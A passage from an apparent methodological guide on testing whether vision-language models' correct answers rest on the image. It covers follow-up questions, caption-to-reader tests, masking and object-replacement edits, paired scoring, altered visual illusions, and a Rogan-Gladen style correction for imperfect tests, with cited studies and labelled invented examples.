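| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

The puzzles have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The three older models scored no better than that on puzzles where they failed to describe the image correctly, which suggests that their answers depended on something the description test measures. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally accurate whether they passed or failed the description.

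Grading errors cannot fully explain why the models answered correctly when the judge had failed their descriptions. The judge and the human graders disagreed on about 13 of Claude's descriptions and 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Suppose every disagreement was a good description that the judge had wrongly failed, and the model answered correctly each time. Claude would still have answered correctly for at least 14 of its other 17 failed descriptions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for at least 11 of its other 15. The newer models may have worked out the answer in hidden reasoning before they wrote the description. They may also have misdescribed panels or options that didn't affect the answer.

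Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn against reading too much into the label and call a failed one "not a reliable signal". The label describes only what the model wrote, and a model can use a detail that it represented internally but left out. If a tester counted every right answer with a failed description as coincidental, Claude would have 27 such answers out of 190 and GPT-4o only 2 out of 177. Claude, the newer model, would look much more dependent on luck, but it is more likely that the rubric produced false fails. A rubric limited to the decisive facts, like the one for justifications, would avoid some of them.

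The VRIQ prompt also had the models describe the answer options, so the hints in the options remained. For the dog question, the tester would leave out the options.

### Evidence that a model reports but does not use

A model can describe the right evidence in an image and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it. *Seeing is not Enough* tested five models on questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. A good reply would list the cars or ask which one the user meant. On the main set of photographs, the models gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time.

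The researchers then told the models to list the visible candidates before answering. Mistral-Small-3.2 still gave a single answer 85% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 54.7%, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only 10% of the time. Marking the objects on the image helped Gemini but hardly changed how the other four responded. Combining the marks with a procedure in which the model inspects the candidates, judges whether one is unique and then decides how to reply reduced single answers to between 8.5% and 12% for all five models.

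The paper presents this as a failure to use evidence the models had already extracted. That fits many of the replies, but the procedure also made clear that listing the candidates or asking for clarification was a proper response. Some models may have detected all the cars and interpreted the question as asking for one colour.

*Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025) separated the two steps more directly. Its tasks showed rendered everyday objects in one of four positions and asked about an object's category or location, sometimes after irrelevant images. In separate conversations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a caption for each image. The researchers then replaced the images with these captions and gave the model the task again. In other versions, they kept the images alongside the captions or replaced the images with true captions.

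| Task | Images only | Own captions only | Images and own captions | True captions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving category | 83.7% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Perceiving location | 44.3% | 73.0% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| Remembering location | 42.2% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 89.6% |

The model answered location questions much better from its own captions than from the images. It could therefore extract many of the locations that it failed to use when it had to look and reason at once. Its answers got worse when it was given the images along with the captions, perhaps because it then attended less to the captions.

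The captions were probably more useful than ordinary descriptions because the prompt asked for category and location, which the tasks tested, and because the model handled one image at a time. Weng and colleagues call the results with the model's own captions and with true captions comparable, but on perceiving location, the results were 26 points higher with true captions. Since the model answered almost perfectly from true captions, most of that gap must come from locations that its own captions got wrong or left out.

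As with other follow-ups, a correct description does not prove that the model used the same evidence when it chose its answer.

### Giving the description to a text-only reader

A stricter check tests whether the description alone is enough to answer the question. The tester gives the description, the question and the four options to a language model that never receives the image. The model answers with a letter, so the tester can mark it with the ordinary answer key. This avoids asking another model to judge whether the description seems good, a judgement that plausible text can sway.

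CaptionQA uses this method on a large scale, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. Yang and colleagues first removed questions that a text-only model could answer without a caption. The model tried each question ten times with the options in a different order, and they discarded the question if it did better than slightly above chance. They also gave the reader an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption", on all questions except yes/no ones. With K ordinary options, the scoring is:

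right answer = 1

wrong answer = 0

"cannot answer" = 1/K + 0.05

On a four-option question, "cannot answer" earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 average for a random guess. A caption with too little information therefore lowers the model's score less than one that misleads the reader. Yang and colleagues tested the reader by giving it questions without captions. For 92.61% of these questions, their chosen reader, Qwen2.5-72B, correctly replied that it could not answer.

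Scores from captions were 9.2–16.4% lower than scores from the images for proprietary models, and 11–32.4% lower for open ones. Models that scored within about 1% of each other on ordinary image questions could differ by up to 32% on this test. Much of the loss may come from captions leaving out details, because each caption was used to answer about 50 questions. *CodecCap* (2026) applies the same method to video, with 1,000 questions sorted into 14 abilities such as counting, direction and speed, which can show what kinds of detail a model's descriptions tend to lack.

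A tester who wants to check existing answers needs two comparison runs. In one, the reader gets no description, which shows how many questions it can answer from the text. In the other, it gets a true description written by a person, which shows how many it can answer when the words are right. In an invented example, the reader gets 40 of 100 questions right with no description, 82 with the model's descriptions and 94 with true ones:

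share of the possible gain = (82 − 40)/(94 − 40) = 78%

Across the whole test, the model's descriptions gave the reader about 78% of the help that true descriptions could give. For a single answer, the check is informative only if the reader fails without a description and succeeds with a true one. If the reader fails even with the true description, its failure with the model's description is not evidence about what the model saw.

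The method can still pass a model that has misread the image. If the model mistakes the buoy for a ball and writes that a tennis ball is floating behind the dog, the reader may choose C because it is the only option the description mentions. The reader could choose "cannot answer" instead, but it may not. The tester can also ask the reader to quote the words it based its choice on, and reject the pass if those words are not about the dog's mouth.

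If the model had the question when it wrote the description, the tester also needs to repeat the run without the image, because models often describe absent images confidently. If the reader also chooses C from that blind description, its correct answer from the original description is weak evidence that the model saw the ball.

### What descriptions leave out

A model may have seen a detail that it leaves out of a description, just as it may have seen an object that it leaves out of a list. *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by classifying each detail as missing from the description, described correctly or described wrongly. Suppose a model's descriptions mention 70 of 100 decisive details and get 63 right. Its precision is 63/70, or 90%, and its recall is 63/100, or 63%. High precision with low recall suggests that the model describes images accurately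 but selectively.

They also turned the details into questions and counted the details that a model failed to convey in its description but got right when asked, which they call "know but cannot tell". The models they tested were significantly better at answering than at describing, so when a description omits a detail, the tester should ask about it directly.

Some details are also hard to put into words. *PromptCap* (2022), which introduced a system that writes captions to suit a given question, lists this as a limitation. Kanade and Ganu found that reasoning in words tended to help with tasks that are easy to describe, such as reading letters or locating things in a grid. It often hurt on tasks such as matching a shape with slightly altered copies or completing a partly drawn figure. They suggest that on these tasks the models were reasoning from their own flawed descriptions instead of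 from the image.

For the same reason, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left puzzles about rotated figures and three-dimensional objects out of their description test. A reader would probably fail many of these puzzles even with a careful human description, so the test would wrongly fail a model that had seen the figure correctly. For such questions, asking the model to mark the relevant part of the figure is probably a better test than asking it to describe the figure.

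## Changing the image to see whether the answer changes

A model can describe the tennis ball accurately and still have chosen C for another reason. To test whether the model both sees the ball and uses it to answer, the tester can replace it with a shoe, as suggested earlier, and ask the same question in a fresh session. An answer based on the image should change from C to B. If the tester changes only something irrelevant to the question, the answer should stay the same.

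Different edits expose different routes to the right letter:

| Edit | Saw the ball | Relied on the wording | Mistook the buoy for a ball | Matched the options to objects anywhere in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shoe replaces the ball in the dog's mouth | B | C | C | B |
| The buoy disappears | C | C | Probably changes | C |
| A shoe appears on the planks, and the ball stays | C | C | C | B or C |

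A model that ignores the question and looks for any of the listed objects would pass the ball-and-shoe test, so the tester also needs an image with the shoe on the planks. A blind run can't distinguish these cases because it removes the whole image.

### Covering the evidence

The simplest edit is to cover the evidence. The tester outlines the ball, fills the outline with black or the surrounding colours, and asks the question again. The tester then does the same with an equally large area that is irrelevant to the answer, such as a patch of planks.

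The second mask controls for the effect of the patch itself. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which describes a training method based on such comparisons, points out that a model reacting mainly to signs of masking should lose about the same amount of support for its answer with either mask.

Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, show how much a random-mask control can matter. They tested small medical models on 300 questions that depend on seeing surgical instruments. One model got 72.7% right with the original images, 36.7% with the instruments blacked out, and 51.3% with a random area of the same size blacked out. Blacking out a random area therefore lowered accuracy by 21.4 points, more than half of the 36-point drop from blacking out the instruments.

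Accuracy can also miss an effect, because a model may become less certain of C without switching to another letter. If the tester has access to the model's probabilities, a more sensitive measure is the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one:

margin = log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of the strongest wrong answer)

evidence effect = margin with an irrelevant area covered − margin with the evidence covered

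In an invented example, covering some planks leaves C at 88% and the next option at 6%, a margin of 2.69. Covering the ball leaves C at 60% and the next option at 20%, a margin of 1.10. The model chooses C both times, but the margins differ by 1.59, which is the evidence effect. If a closed model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the tester can ask the question many times with each version of the image and compare how often the model chooses C.

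Lan and colleagues found that two models with the same accuracy could depend on the evidence to very different degrees. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to identify whether a given region of the retina contained hard exudates (fatty deposits). The first was trained only on original images. The second was also trained to lower its support for the right answer when the region was blacked out.

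| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on original images | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy lost with the evidence covered | 3.8 points | 16.9 points |
| Accuracy lost with a random area covered | −0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Evidence effect with black patches | 0.79 | 2.02 |
| Evidence effect with patches filled from nearby pixels | 0.78 | 1.20 |

Lan and colleagues averaged the evidence effect over the questions where exudates were present. The second version's response was much weaker when the patches were not black, so part of it was probably a learned reaction to black patches. Even with those patches, its response exceeded the first version's, which suggests some of the extra dependence was real. They caution that their tests measure dependence under particular edits and do not establish causal grounding.

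The accuracy figures are also limited because covering a region gives the model no reason to change a correct answer that the region contains no exudates. *Seeing without Looking* has the same problem with questions about whether an object is in a photograph. When the researchers blacked out three quarters of each image, Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy fell from 97% to 77%. It fell from 95% to 58% on questions whose answer was "yes", but only from 99% to 96% on the others. Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question.

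### Replacing the object

Covering the ball also leaves the dog question without a clear right answer. A model might reasonably guess that a dog with a round black patch at its mouth is holding a ball. Replacing the ball with a shoe avoids this problem because B is then correct.

*Seeing without Looking* compares covering with replacing, using questions from the POPE benchmark about objects that really were in the photographs. Software located each object and traced its outline. The researchers blacked out either the outline or the whole rectangle around it. In a third version, they had Gemini 3 replace the object with an unrelated one and checked the results by hand. Of 149 suitable questions, 117 had a usable replacement. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to the question of whether the original object was there:

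| Model | Original | Outline covered | Rectangle covered | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The high figures for covered outlines don't prove that the models ignored the object. A black patch in the exact shape of a baseball glove on a player's hand is still good evidence of a glove. Errors in the last column are harder to justify, because the right answer was always "no". But the four models with the lowest figures changed most of their answers, so they were clearly using the object in many cases. All six are fairly small open models, and the strongest current models may do better.

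Changing the image often shifted the models' probabilities without changing their answers. With the original images, the average margin between "yes" and "no" was 4.56, which makes "yes" about 96 times as likely as "no". With the outline covered, the margin fell to 2.20, or about 9 times as likely. Support for "yes" weakened in 86% of cases, although most answers stayed the same. After replacement, the margin was 1.05, so "yes" was still nearly three times as likely as "no".

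The researchers also tried adding an "unknown" option, but only with damage to the whole image. When random noise made up 75% of the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B chose it 78% of the time. Molmo-7B chose it 16% of the time, and the other four models 3% or less. When three quarters of the image was blacked out, no model chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time.

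When the researchers replaced the photograph with a plain black picture, the models rarely chose "unknown". Most of them answered "no" to every question. That answer is correct if the question is about the picture, since a black picture shows no baseball glove, but "unknown" is better if the question is about the scene behind the black area. A tester who offers "unknown" as an option should say in the prompt which of these the question is about.

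With multiple-choice questions, the tester can choose a replacement image that makes a particular wrong option correct. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers did this for medical questions by finding images of the same type and body part that matched one of the wrong diagnoses, and they reviewed each image by hand. A model that understood the images should have switched to that diagnosis, but accuracy dropped sharply for all the models. A different real image avoids the marks that editing leaves, but it may differ from the original in many other ways.

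### Scoring images in pairs

Once the tester has two images with different right answers to the same question, they can score the images as a pair, giving the model a point only if it gets both right. As with paired yes/no questions, guessing between two options earns the point 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single image. With four options, guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time on a pair and 25% on a single image. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer never passes a pair.

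In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about ordinary pictures and altered ones, including a puma with five legs. They got every original right but only 25.11% of the altered versions. The average is about 63%, which looks better than guessing. If a model must get both versions of a picture right to score, the result is 25.11%, almost exactly what guessing would give.

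*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the idea to real photographs, with 7,600 combinations of image, question and answer. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and the right answer to each question differs between the photographs. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) explains the three ways of scoring a group:

| Score | What the model must get right | Chance of passing by guessing between two answers |
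|---|---|---|
| Question accuracy | One question for both photographs | 25% |
| Image accuracy | Both questions for one photograph | 25% |
| Group accuracy | All four combinations | 6.25% |

The NaturalBench researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers without the photographs. This text-only model did far better than chance on several earlier benchmarks, but not on NaturalBench.

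The same rule works for captions. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Winoground, which has pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. The model must choose the right caption for each of two images.

Scoring in pairs makes false fails more common, as requiring several right follow-ups does. It can also produce false passes if the photographs differ in another way that hints at the answer. For example, if the dog with the shoe were indoors, a model might choose B because shoes are more common indoors than on a jetty.

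### Visual illusions with a false textbook answer

Visual illusions are a useful example because models have probably encountered the famous ones, and their explanations, in training. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small circles looks bigger than the one surrounded by large circles. A model that answers "the same size" may have compared the circles, or it may have recognised the figure and recalled the textbook answer. Researchers can separate these possibilities by enlarging one of the central circles so that the textbook answer is false.

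Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, altered images of 14 kinds of illusion to see whether models' answers changed. They called the unaltered figures genuine illusions and the altered ones fake illusions. In a fake size illusion, for example, the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. For each figure, they asked which shape was bigger (or darker, and so on) and, separately, which appeared so. They also drew control versions without the inducers, the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion.

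The models had to get both questions right. Their percentages correspond to these counts, where the last two rows include only the figures whose genuine version the model had got right:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 21 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Matching fake illusions | 3 of 21 | 0 of 17 |
| The same fake illusions without inducers | 11 of 21 | 2 of 17 |

On the fake illusions, both models usually answered that one shape looked bigger but the two were really the same size. The most common human answer was right for every fake illusion. Judged only on the genuine illusions, the models would have seemed to understand them about as well as people (62.5%).

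The control figures support different explanations for the two models' errors. GPT-4o did much better without the inducers, which fits the idea that the inducers had prompted it to recall the textbook answer. Claude 3.5 nearly always failed even without them, so recognising the illusion can't be the main reason for its errors. It may have had trouble with small differences between simple shapes, or generally tended to answer "the same".

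In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale, with 27 illusions and 15 models. They altered each figure by ten different amounts and made controls without inducers, the parts of a figure that cause the illusion. They also asked opposite questions, such as whether two lines were the same and whether they were different, and required both answers to be right.

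| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% |

The first four models all average about 48% across original and altered illusions, but they behave very differently. GPT-5 gave the textbook answer almost regardless of the figure, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered figures than on the originals.

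GPT-5 also lost 44 points on the controls, where there was no famous illusion to recognise. Recall therefore can't explain the whole 87-point drop on the illusions. Sun and colleagues compare the two drops by dividing one by the other:

illusion multiplier = drop on the illusions/drop on the controls

GPT-5's multiplier is 87.27/44.31 = 1.97, which the paper interprets as memory overriding vision. A low multiplier is not necessarily a good sign. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's is 0.13, largely because it did so badly on the original illusions that its score could not fall much further.

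Sun and colleagues then told the models to disregard prior knowledge and judge only from the image. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 1.98% to 65.95% on altered figures but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% on the originals. The researchers take this as evidence that the model can detect the differences when it stops relying on memory. The controls support this interpretation: with the same instruction, GPT-5 was correct on 100% of the equal shapes and 65.37% of the unequal ones.

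The fall in accuracy on the original illusions needs another explanation, since GPT-5 was now wrong about shapes that were equal. It may have been subject to something like the illusion. The instruction to rely on "direct visual perception" may also have led it to report how the figure looks, based on learned information that people see a difference.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, separated questions about appearance from questions about fact. He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a reversed version and a control without inducers, the parts of an image that cause the illusion. When an illusion compares two sides, such as two lines that seem to differ in length, reversing the inducers moves the effect to the other side. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about each image in eight ways,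 from giving them a false fact to telling them the true answer, and collected 460,800 answers.

When the question was which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When it was which line looked longer, the illusory answers returned, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. To check that these answers followed the image, Watanabe took all the answers that named a side and calculated:

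direction = answers naming the side predicted by the illusion/all answers naming a side

A model that always picks the top line would score 0.5, because the predicted side changes when the figure is reversed. Sonnet with reasoning scored 0.85 after being told the truth, while Haiku without reasoning scored 0.55. At that stage, 16 of the 25 illusions affected Sonnet in a way that depended on the image.

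The models' answers followed the arrangement of the inducers in drawings they had not seen before, which partly favours perception over recall. But a model could get the same result by detecting which circle has the smaller inducers and recalling that people say such circles look bigger. Watanabe acknowledges that his data can't distinguish this use of the image from experiencing the illusion.

The results for other figures are stronger evidence of recall. Both models almost always reported motion in the Ouchi pattern and a spiral in the Fraser figure, even in control versions that don't produce those effects in people. They also usually reported a triangle in the Kanizsa figure after Watanabe had turned its corner shapes outwards so that no triangle appeared.

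He also tested whether the models could detect real differences of 10% in length, size or brightness. Haiku without reasoning chose the correct side 77% of the time, and the other three set-ups each did so at least 99% of the time. These results are much better than those of the 2025 models on altered controls, although the two tests used different images and questions.

However, only the controls contained these real differences. In the full illusions, the compared shapes were always equal, so "the same" was both the true answer and the textbook one. The study therefore doesn't show whether the newer models would detect a real difference inside a famous figure, which is where GPT-5 did so badly. Watanabe has released the code that draws the images, so a tester could check this by adding a 10% difference to the full illusions.

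### When an edit gives the wrong result

Any edit can change more than intended. A program that replaces the ball with a shoe may also redraw the dog's jaw or remove the buoy, and a model might respond to that instead. The tester should compare the two images closely and ask people to answer the question about the edited one. If people don't choose B, the test shouldn't require the model to choose it.

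Even a precise edit can leave traces that influence the model. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) reports that drawing the same mask in a different style could substantially change a model's answer, and that marking the correct region sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Those masks marked the evidence instead of hiding it, but a patch or an edited object could well have similar effects. Sun and colleagues found that overlaying guide marks or grids lowered accuracy on altered size illusions for 13 of the 15 models.

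A sham edit can help to measure this. The tester uses the same program to replace the tennis ball with another yellow tennis ball, then checks that the model still chooses C. If it doesn't, a switch to B after the shoe edit is weak evidence. Implausible edits are a separate problem. A shoe is a fair replacement because dogs do carry shoes, but a model might treat a small piano as a misreading and choose a more likely answer instead.

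A change to the image can also be detectable in a model's image encoder without changing the model's answer. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that each question was about. Depending on the model and benchmark, this left the output probabilities almost unchanged for 40–97% of questions. On 83 such questions, probes of the models' image encoders could tell blurred images from clean ones 72–79% of the time (chance is 50%), but the models' preferred answers changed in only 2–11% of cases.

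Zhang concludes that the encoders represent the change but the rest of the model fails to use it. However, the probes only had to detect blur, so their success doesn't show whether the encoders kept the fact that decided the answer. Some objects may also have remained recognisable in the blurred images. A lack of response to blurring doesn't reliably indicate a mistake either. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 15% of the questions where blurring affected it least and 25% of those where blurring affected it most.

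If the model still chooses C after the shoe edit, the tester can show it the edited photograph in a fresh session and ask what is in the dog's mouth. An answer of "a shoe" suggests that the model could see the change but didn't use it when choosing C. If it answers "a ball", it probably missed the change, perhaps because the shoe was small or badly drawn. It may still have chosen C originally because it saw the real ball in the unedited photograph.

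## Combining the tests into one estimate

Two tests can disagree about the same answer. For example, a model may name the tennis ball correctly in a follow-up question but still choose C after the tester replaces the ball with a shoe. Any test can also pass an answer that was not grounded or fail one that was. A tester who knows roughly how often a test makes each mistake can estimate what share of a model's correct answers were grounded, but cannot say for certain which ones.

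### A full protocol

1. Before running the model, write down the decisive fact for each item, the follow-ups about it, and the replies that will count as a pass.
2. Run the whole test with the images and again without them, using the same prompts.
3. Draw a random sample of the correct answers to audit, and a second sample of wrong answers for comparison.
4. For every sampled item, ask for a justification in the original conversation, then put each follow-up to the model in a fresh session.
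5. Repeat the follow-ups without the images.
6. Where possible, edit the image so that a different option becomes correct, and ask the original question again.
7. Report each test separately, counting refusals and unusable replies on their own, and only then give a combined score.

Comparing how often correct and wrong answers pass a follow-up helps show whether it is related to the original question. If 62% of the correct answers pass and only 30% of the wrong ones do, the follow-up and the original question are probably linked. If the rates are about equal, as they were for GPT-4o on the MMMU part of MMEvalPro, the link is doubtful.

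Dropping an item as soon as it fails one test saves money, and it doesn't change any verdicts if an answer has to pass every test. But it leaves the later tests with missing results, and Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that error rates calculated from such partial results are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for what is missing.

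The blind follow-ups are necessary because models readily describe images they were not given, and these made-up descriptions can be biased. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose nonexistent medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result. A blind follow-up may therefore pass more often when the right answer is a disease, so a tester working with medical images should calculate the blind pass rate separately for healthy and diseased cases.

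Reporting each test separately matters because a single figure can look good for a bad reason. In *Hob-VL* (2026), a benchmark of logical questions about images, the model GLM gave conflicting answers to only 1.67% of paired questions in one setting, but it answered "yes" 98.6% of the time and its accuracy was 50.37%. With reasoning switched on, 827 of its replies were invalid, nearly all because it ran out of space, which doesn't show what it perceived.

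The tests also measure different things. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes edits to the visual evidence that models cite in their explanations. Some models updated their answer after the edit but still cited evidence that was no longer there, so they pass the image-change test but fail the justification test.

The tester should also state what each follow-up gave the model. In *Reading What Images Imply* (2026), one task supplies a region of the image and asks for the matching phrase, while another supplies the phrase and asks for the region. Success at either task shows what the model can do when given that region or phrase.

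### Requiring every test or any test

Suppose that 485 of a model's 700 correct answers are grounded, which is 69%. Three tests each pass 85% of grounded answers and 10% of ungrounded ones, and their mistakes are independent. The share of answers that pass depends heavily on how the tester combines the tests:

| Rule | Grounded answers that pass | Ungrounded answers that pass | Share of the 700 that pass |
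|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 85% | 10% | 62% |
| All three | 61% | 0.1% | 43% |
| At least two of three | 94% | 3% | 66% |
| Any one of three | 99.7% | 27% | 77% |

Counting an answer as grounded only if it passes all three tests gives a low estimate, because each test can fail a grounded answer by mistake and only 61% of grounded answers (0.85³) pass all three. Accepting a pass on any one test gives a high estimate, because 27% of ungrounded answers (1 − 0.9³) pass at least one by mistake. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same pattern for medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*.

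In practice, the tests' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the ball is tiny, the model may fail all three tests because it can't name, mark or describe something so small. If a ball is an obvious guess for what a dog has in its mouth, the model may pass both the naming and the description test without seeing it. When mistakes overlap like this, requiring every test removes fewer false passes than the table suggests, and in the extreme case 10% of ungrounded answers would still pass all three. However much the mistakes overlap, the "all" rule passes at most as many answers as the strictest single test, and the "any" rule passes at least as many as the most lenient one.

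Several benchmarks use the "all" rule. *HallusionBench* (2023) has one score that counts a figure only if the model answers every question about it correctly, and another that counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for every linked figure. Genuine accuracy and the joint answer-and-location score for videos work the same way. These scores are useful for ranking models strictly, but they don't estimate how many answers were grounded.

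The tester should choose one rule for combining the tests in advance and measure how often that rule as a whole makes each kind of mistake. Multiplying the error rates of the separate tests would again assume that their errors are independent.

### Correcting for the test's mistakes

The tester sees the share of answers that pass and has to estimate from it the share that are grounded. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the raw share of positive results is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the correction.

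Let g be the share of correct answers that are grounded, s the share of grounded answers that pass, and f the share of ungrounded answers that pass (the false-pass rate). The passes come from both groups:

share that pass = s × g + f × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives:

g = (share that pass − f)/(s − f)

In an invented example, a model gets 700 of 1,000 items right. The tester audits 200 of the 700, chosen at random, and 124 of them (62%) pass. If the test passes 85% of grounded answers and 10% of ungrounded ones, then:

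g = (0.62 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 69%

That is about 485 of the 700 correct answers, so the other 215 or so were coincidentally correct. If the items have four options, the standard guessing formula gives an estimate of 100 lucky guesses, which would leave about 115 correct answers that came from text cues, memory and misreadings.

Auditing 200 answers instead of all 700 adds sampling error. The 95% margin is:

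1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 9 points

The estimate therefore runs from about 60% to 78%, or roughly 420 to 550 grounded answers, and even this range takes both error rates as exactly known. If the false-pass rate is really 30%, the same 62% gives (0.62 − 0.30)/(0.85 − 0.30) = 58%, or about 407 grounded answers. The rate at which grounded answers pass matters just as much:

| Grounded answers that pass | Estimate if 10% of ungrounded answers pass | Estimate if 30% of ungrounded answers pass |
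|---|---|---|
| 95% | 61% | 49% |
| 85% | 69% | 58% |
| 70% | 87% | 80% |

The raw pass rate can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to model judges and gives the pass rate at which the error changes direction. With the original error rates, this threshold is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 40%. Above it, false fails outnumber false passes, so the raw rate is too low, as it is here. With a false-pass rate of 30%, the threshold rises to 67%, and the raw rate of 62% is slightly too high.

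The correction describes the group and does not change the verdict on any one answer. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for how far to trust a single positive result:

chance that a passing answer is grounded = s × g/(share that pass) = 0.85 × 0.69/0.62 = 95%

By the same reasoning, 27% of the answers that fail are grounded, so a tester who marked all 76 failed answers in the audit as coincidental would be wrong about 21 of them. With a false-pass rate of 30%, the chance that a passing answer is grounded falls to 80%.

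### Where the two error rates come from

The blind follow-ups give a first estimate of the false-pass rate. If the model names the decisive fact, such as the tennis ball, in 10% of the follow-ups without the image, the estimated rate for this kind of lucky pass is 10%. That is probably too low for ungrounded answers, which are likely to come from items with a predictable answer, because the follow-ups on those items will often be predictable too. The tester can check this by calculating the blind pass rate only for items whose original question the model also answered correctly without the image. That rate could easily be 30%.

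Blind follow-ups also miss false passes in which the follow-up itself leads the model to find the ball. Runs without the image can't measure how often this happens. Ben-Levi and colleagues likewise treat comparison with a blind reply as only a proxy for whether a model ignored the image.

The image edits can help fill this gap. If the model still chooses C after a clear, well-made edit puts a shoe in the dog's mouth, its original answer probably did not depend on the ball. To estimate the false-pass rate, the tester can collect such cases and see how many pass the follow-ups on the original images. This estimate may be too high, because in some cases the model will have seen the real ball and missed the shoe.

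To estimate false fails, the tester needs images that the model is known to perceive. These can come from simple photographs in which the evidence is large and unobstructed, or from items that the model gets wrong without the image and for which it changes its answer correctly after each of several image edits. The false-fail rate is the share of these items that fail the follow-ups. Both sources favour easy images, and the model will probably fail more follow-ups when the evidence is small or half hidden.

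The wrong answers from the audit are no substitute for known ungrounded cases, because a model can see the evidence and then reason badly.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, stress that the error rates must carry over to the sample under study. They also point out that some combinations of error rates are incompatible with the data. For example, if 62% of answers passed a test that passes only 55% of grounded answers and 10% of ungrounded ones, the estimate would be that 116% of the answers were grounded.

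Estimating the error rates from only a few cases also adds random error. If each rate in the invented example came from 50 known cases, the margin of error would grow from 9 points to about 13. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 points, mostly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 people.

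Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then using more of the checks to measure whichever error rate adds more uncertainty. In the invented example, that means nearly three known grounded cases for every ungrounded one. This allocation reduces random error but does not correct a false-pass rate measured on the wrong kind of case.

The simple margin used here is also only approximate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it assumes a normal distribution. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random thousands of times and recalculates the estimate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this for a model judge, GPT-5.4, which had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94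 dissimilar ones in a check against known labels. The researchers redrew both these error rates and the scientific papers that the pairs came from 10,000 times. They redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. A tester who asks several questions about each image should redraw whole images for the same reason.

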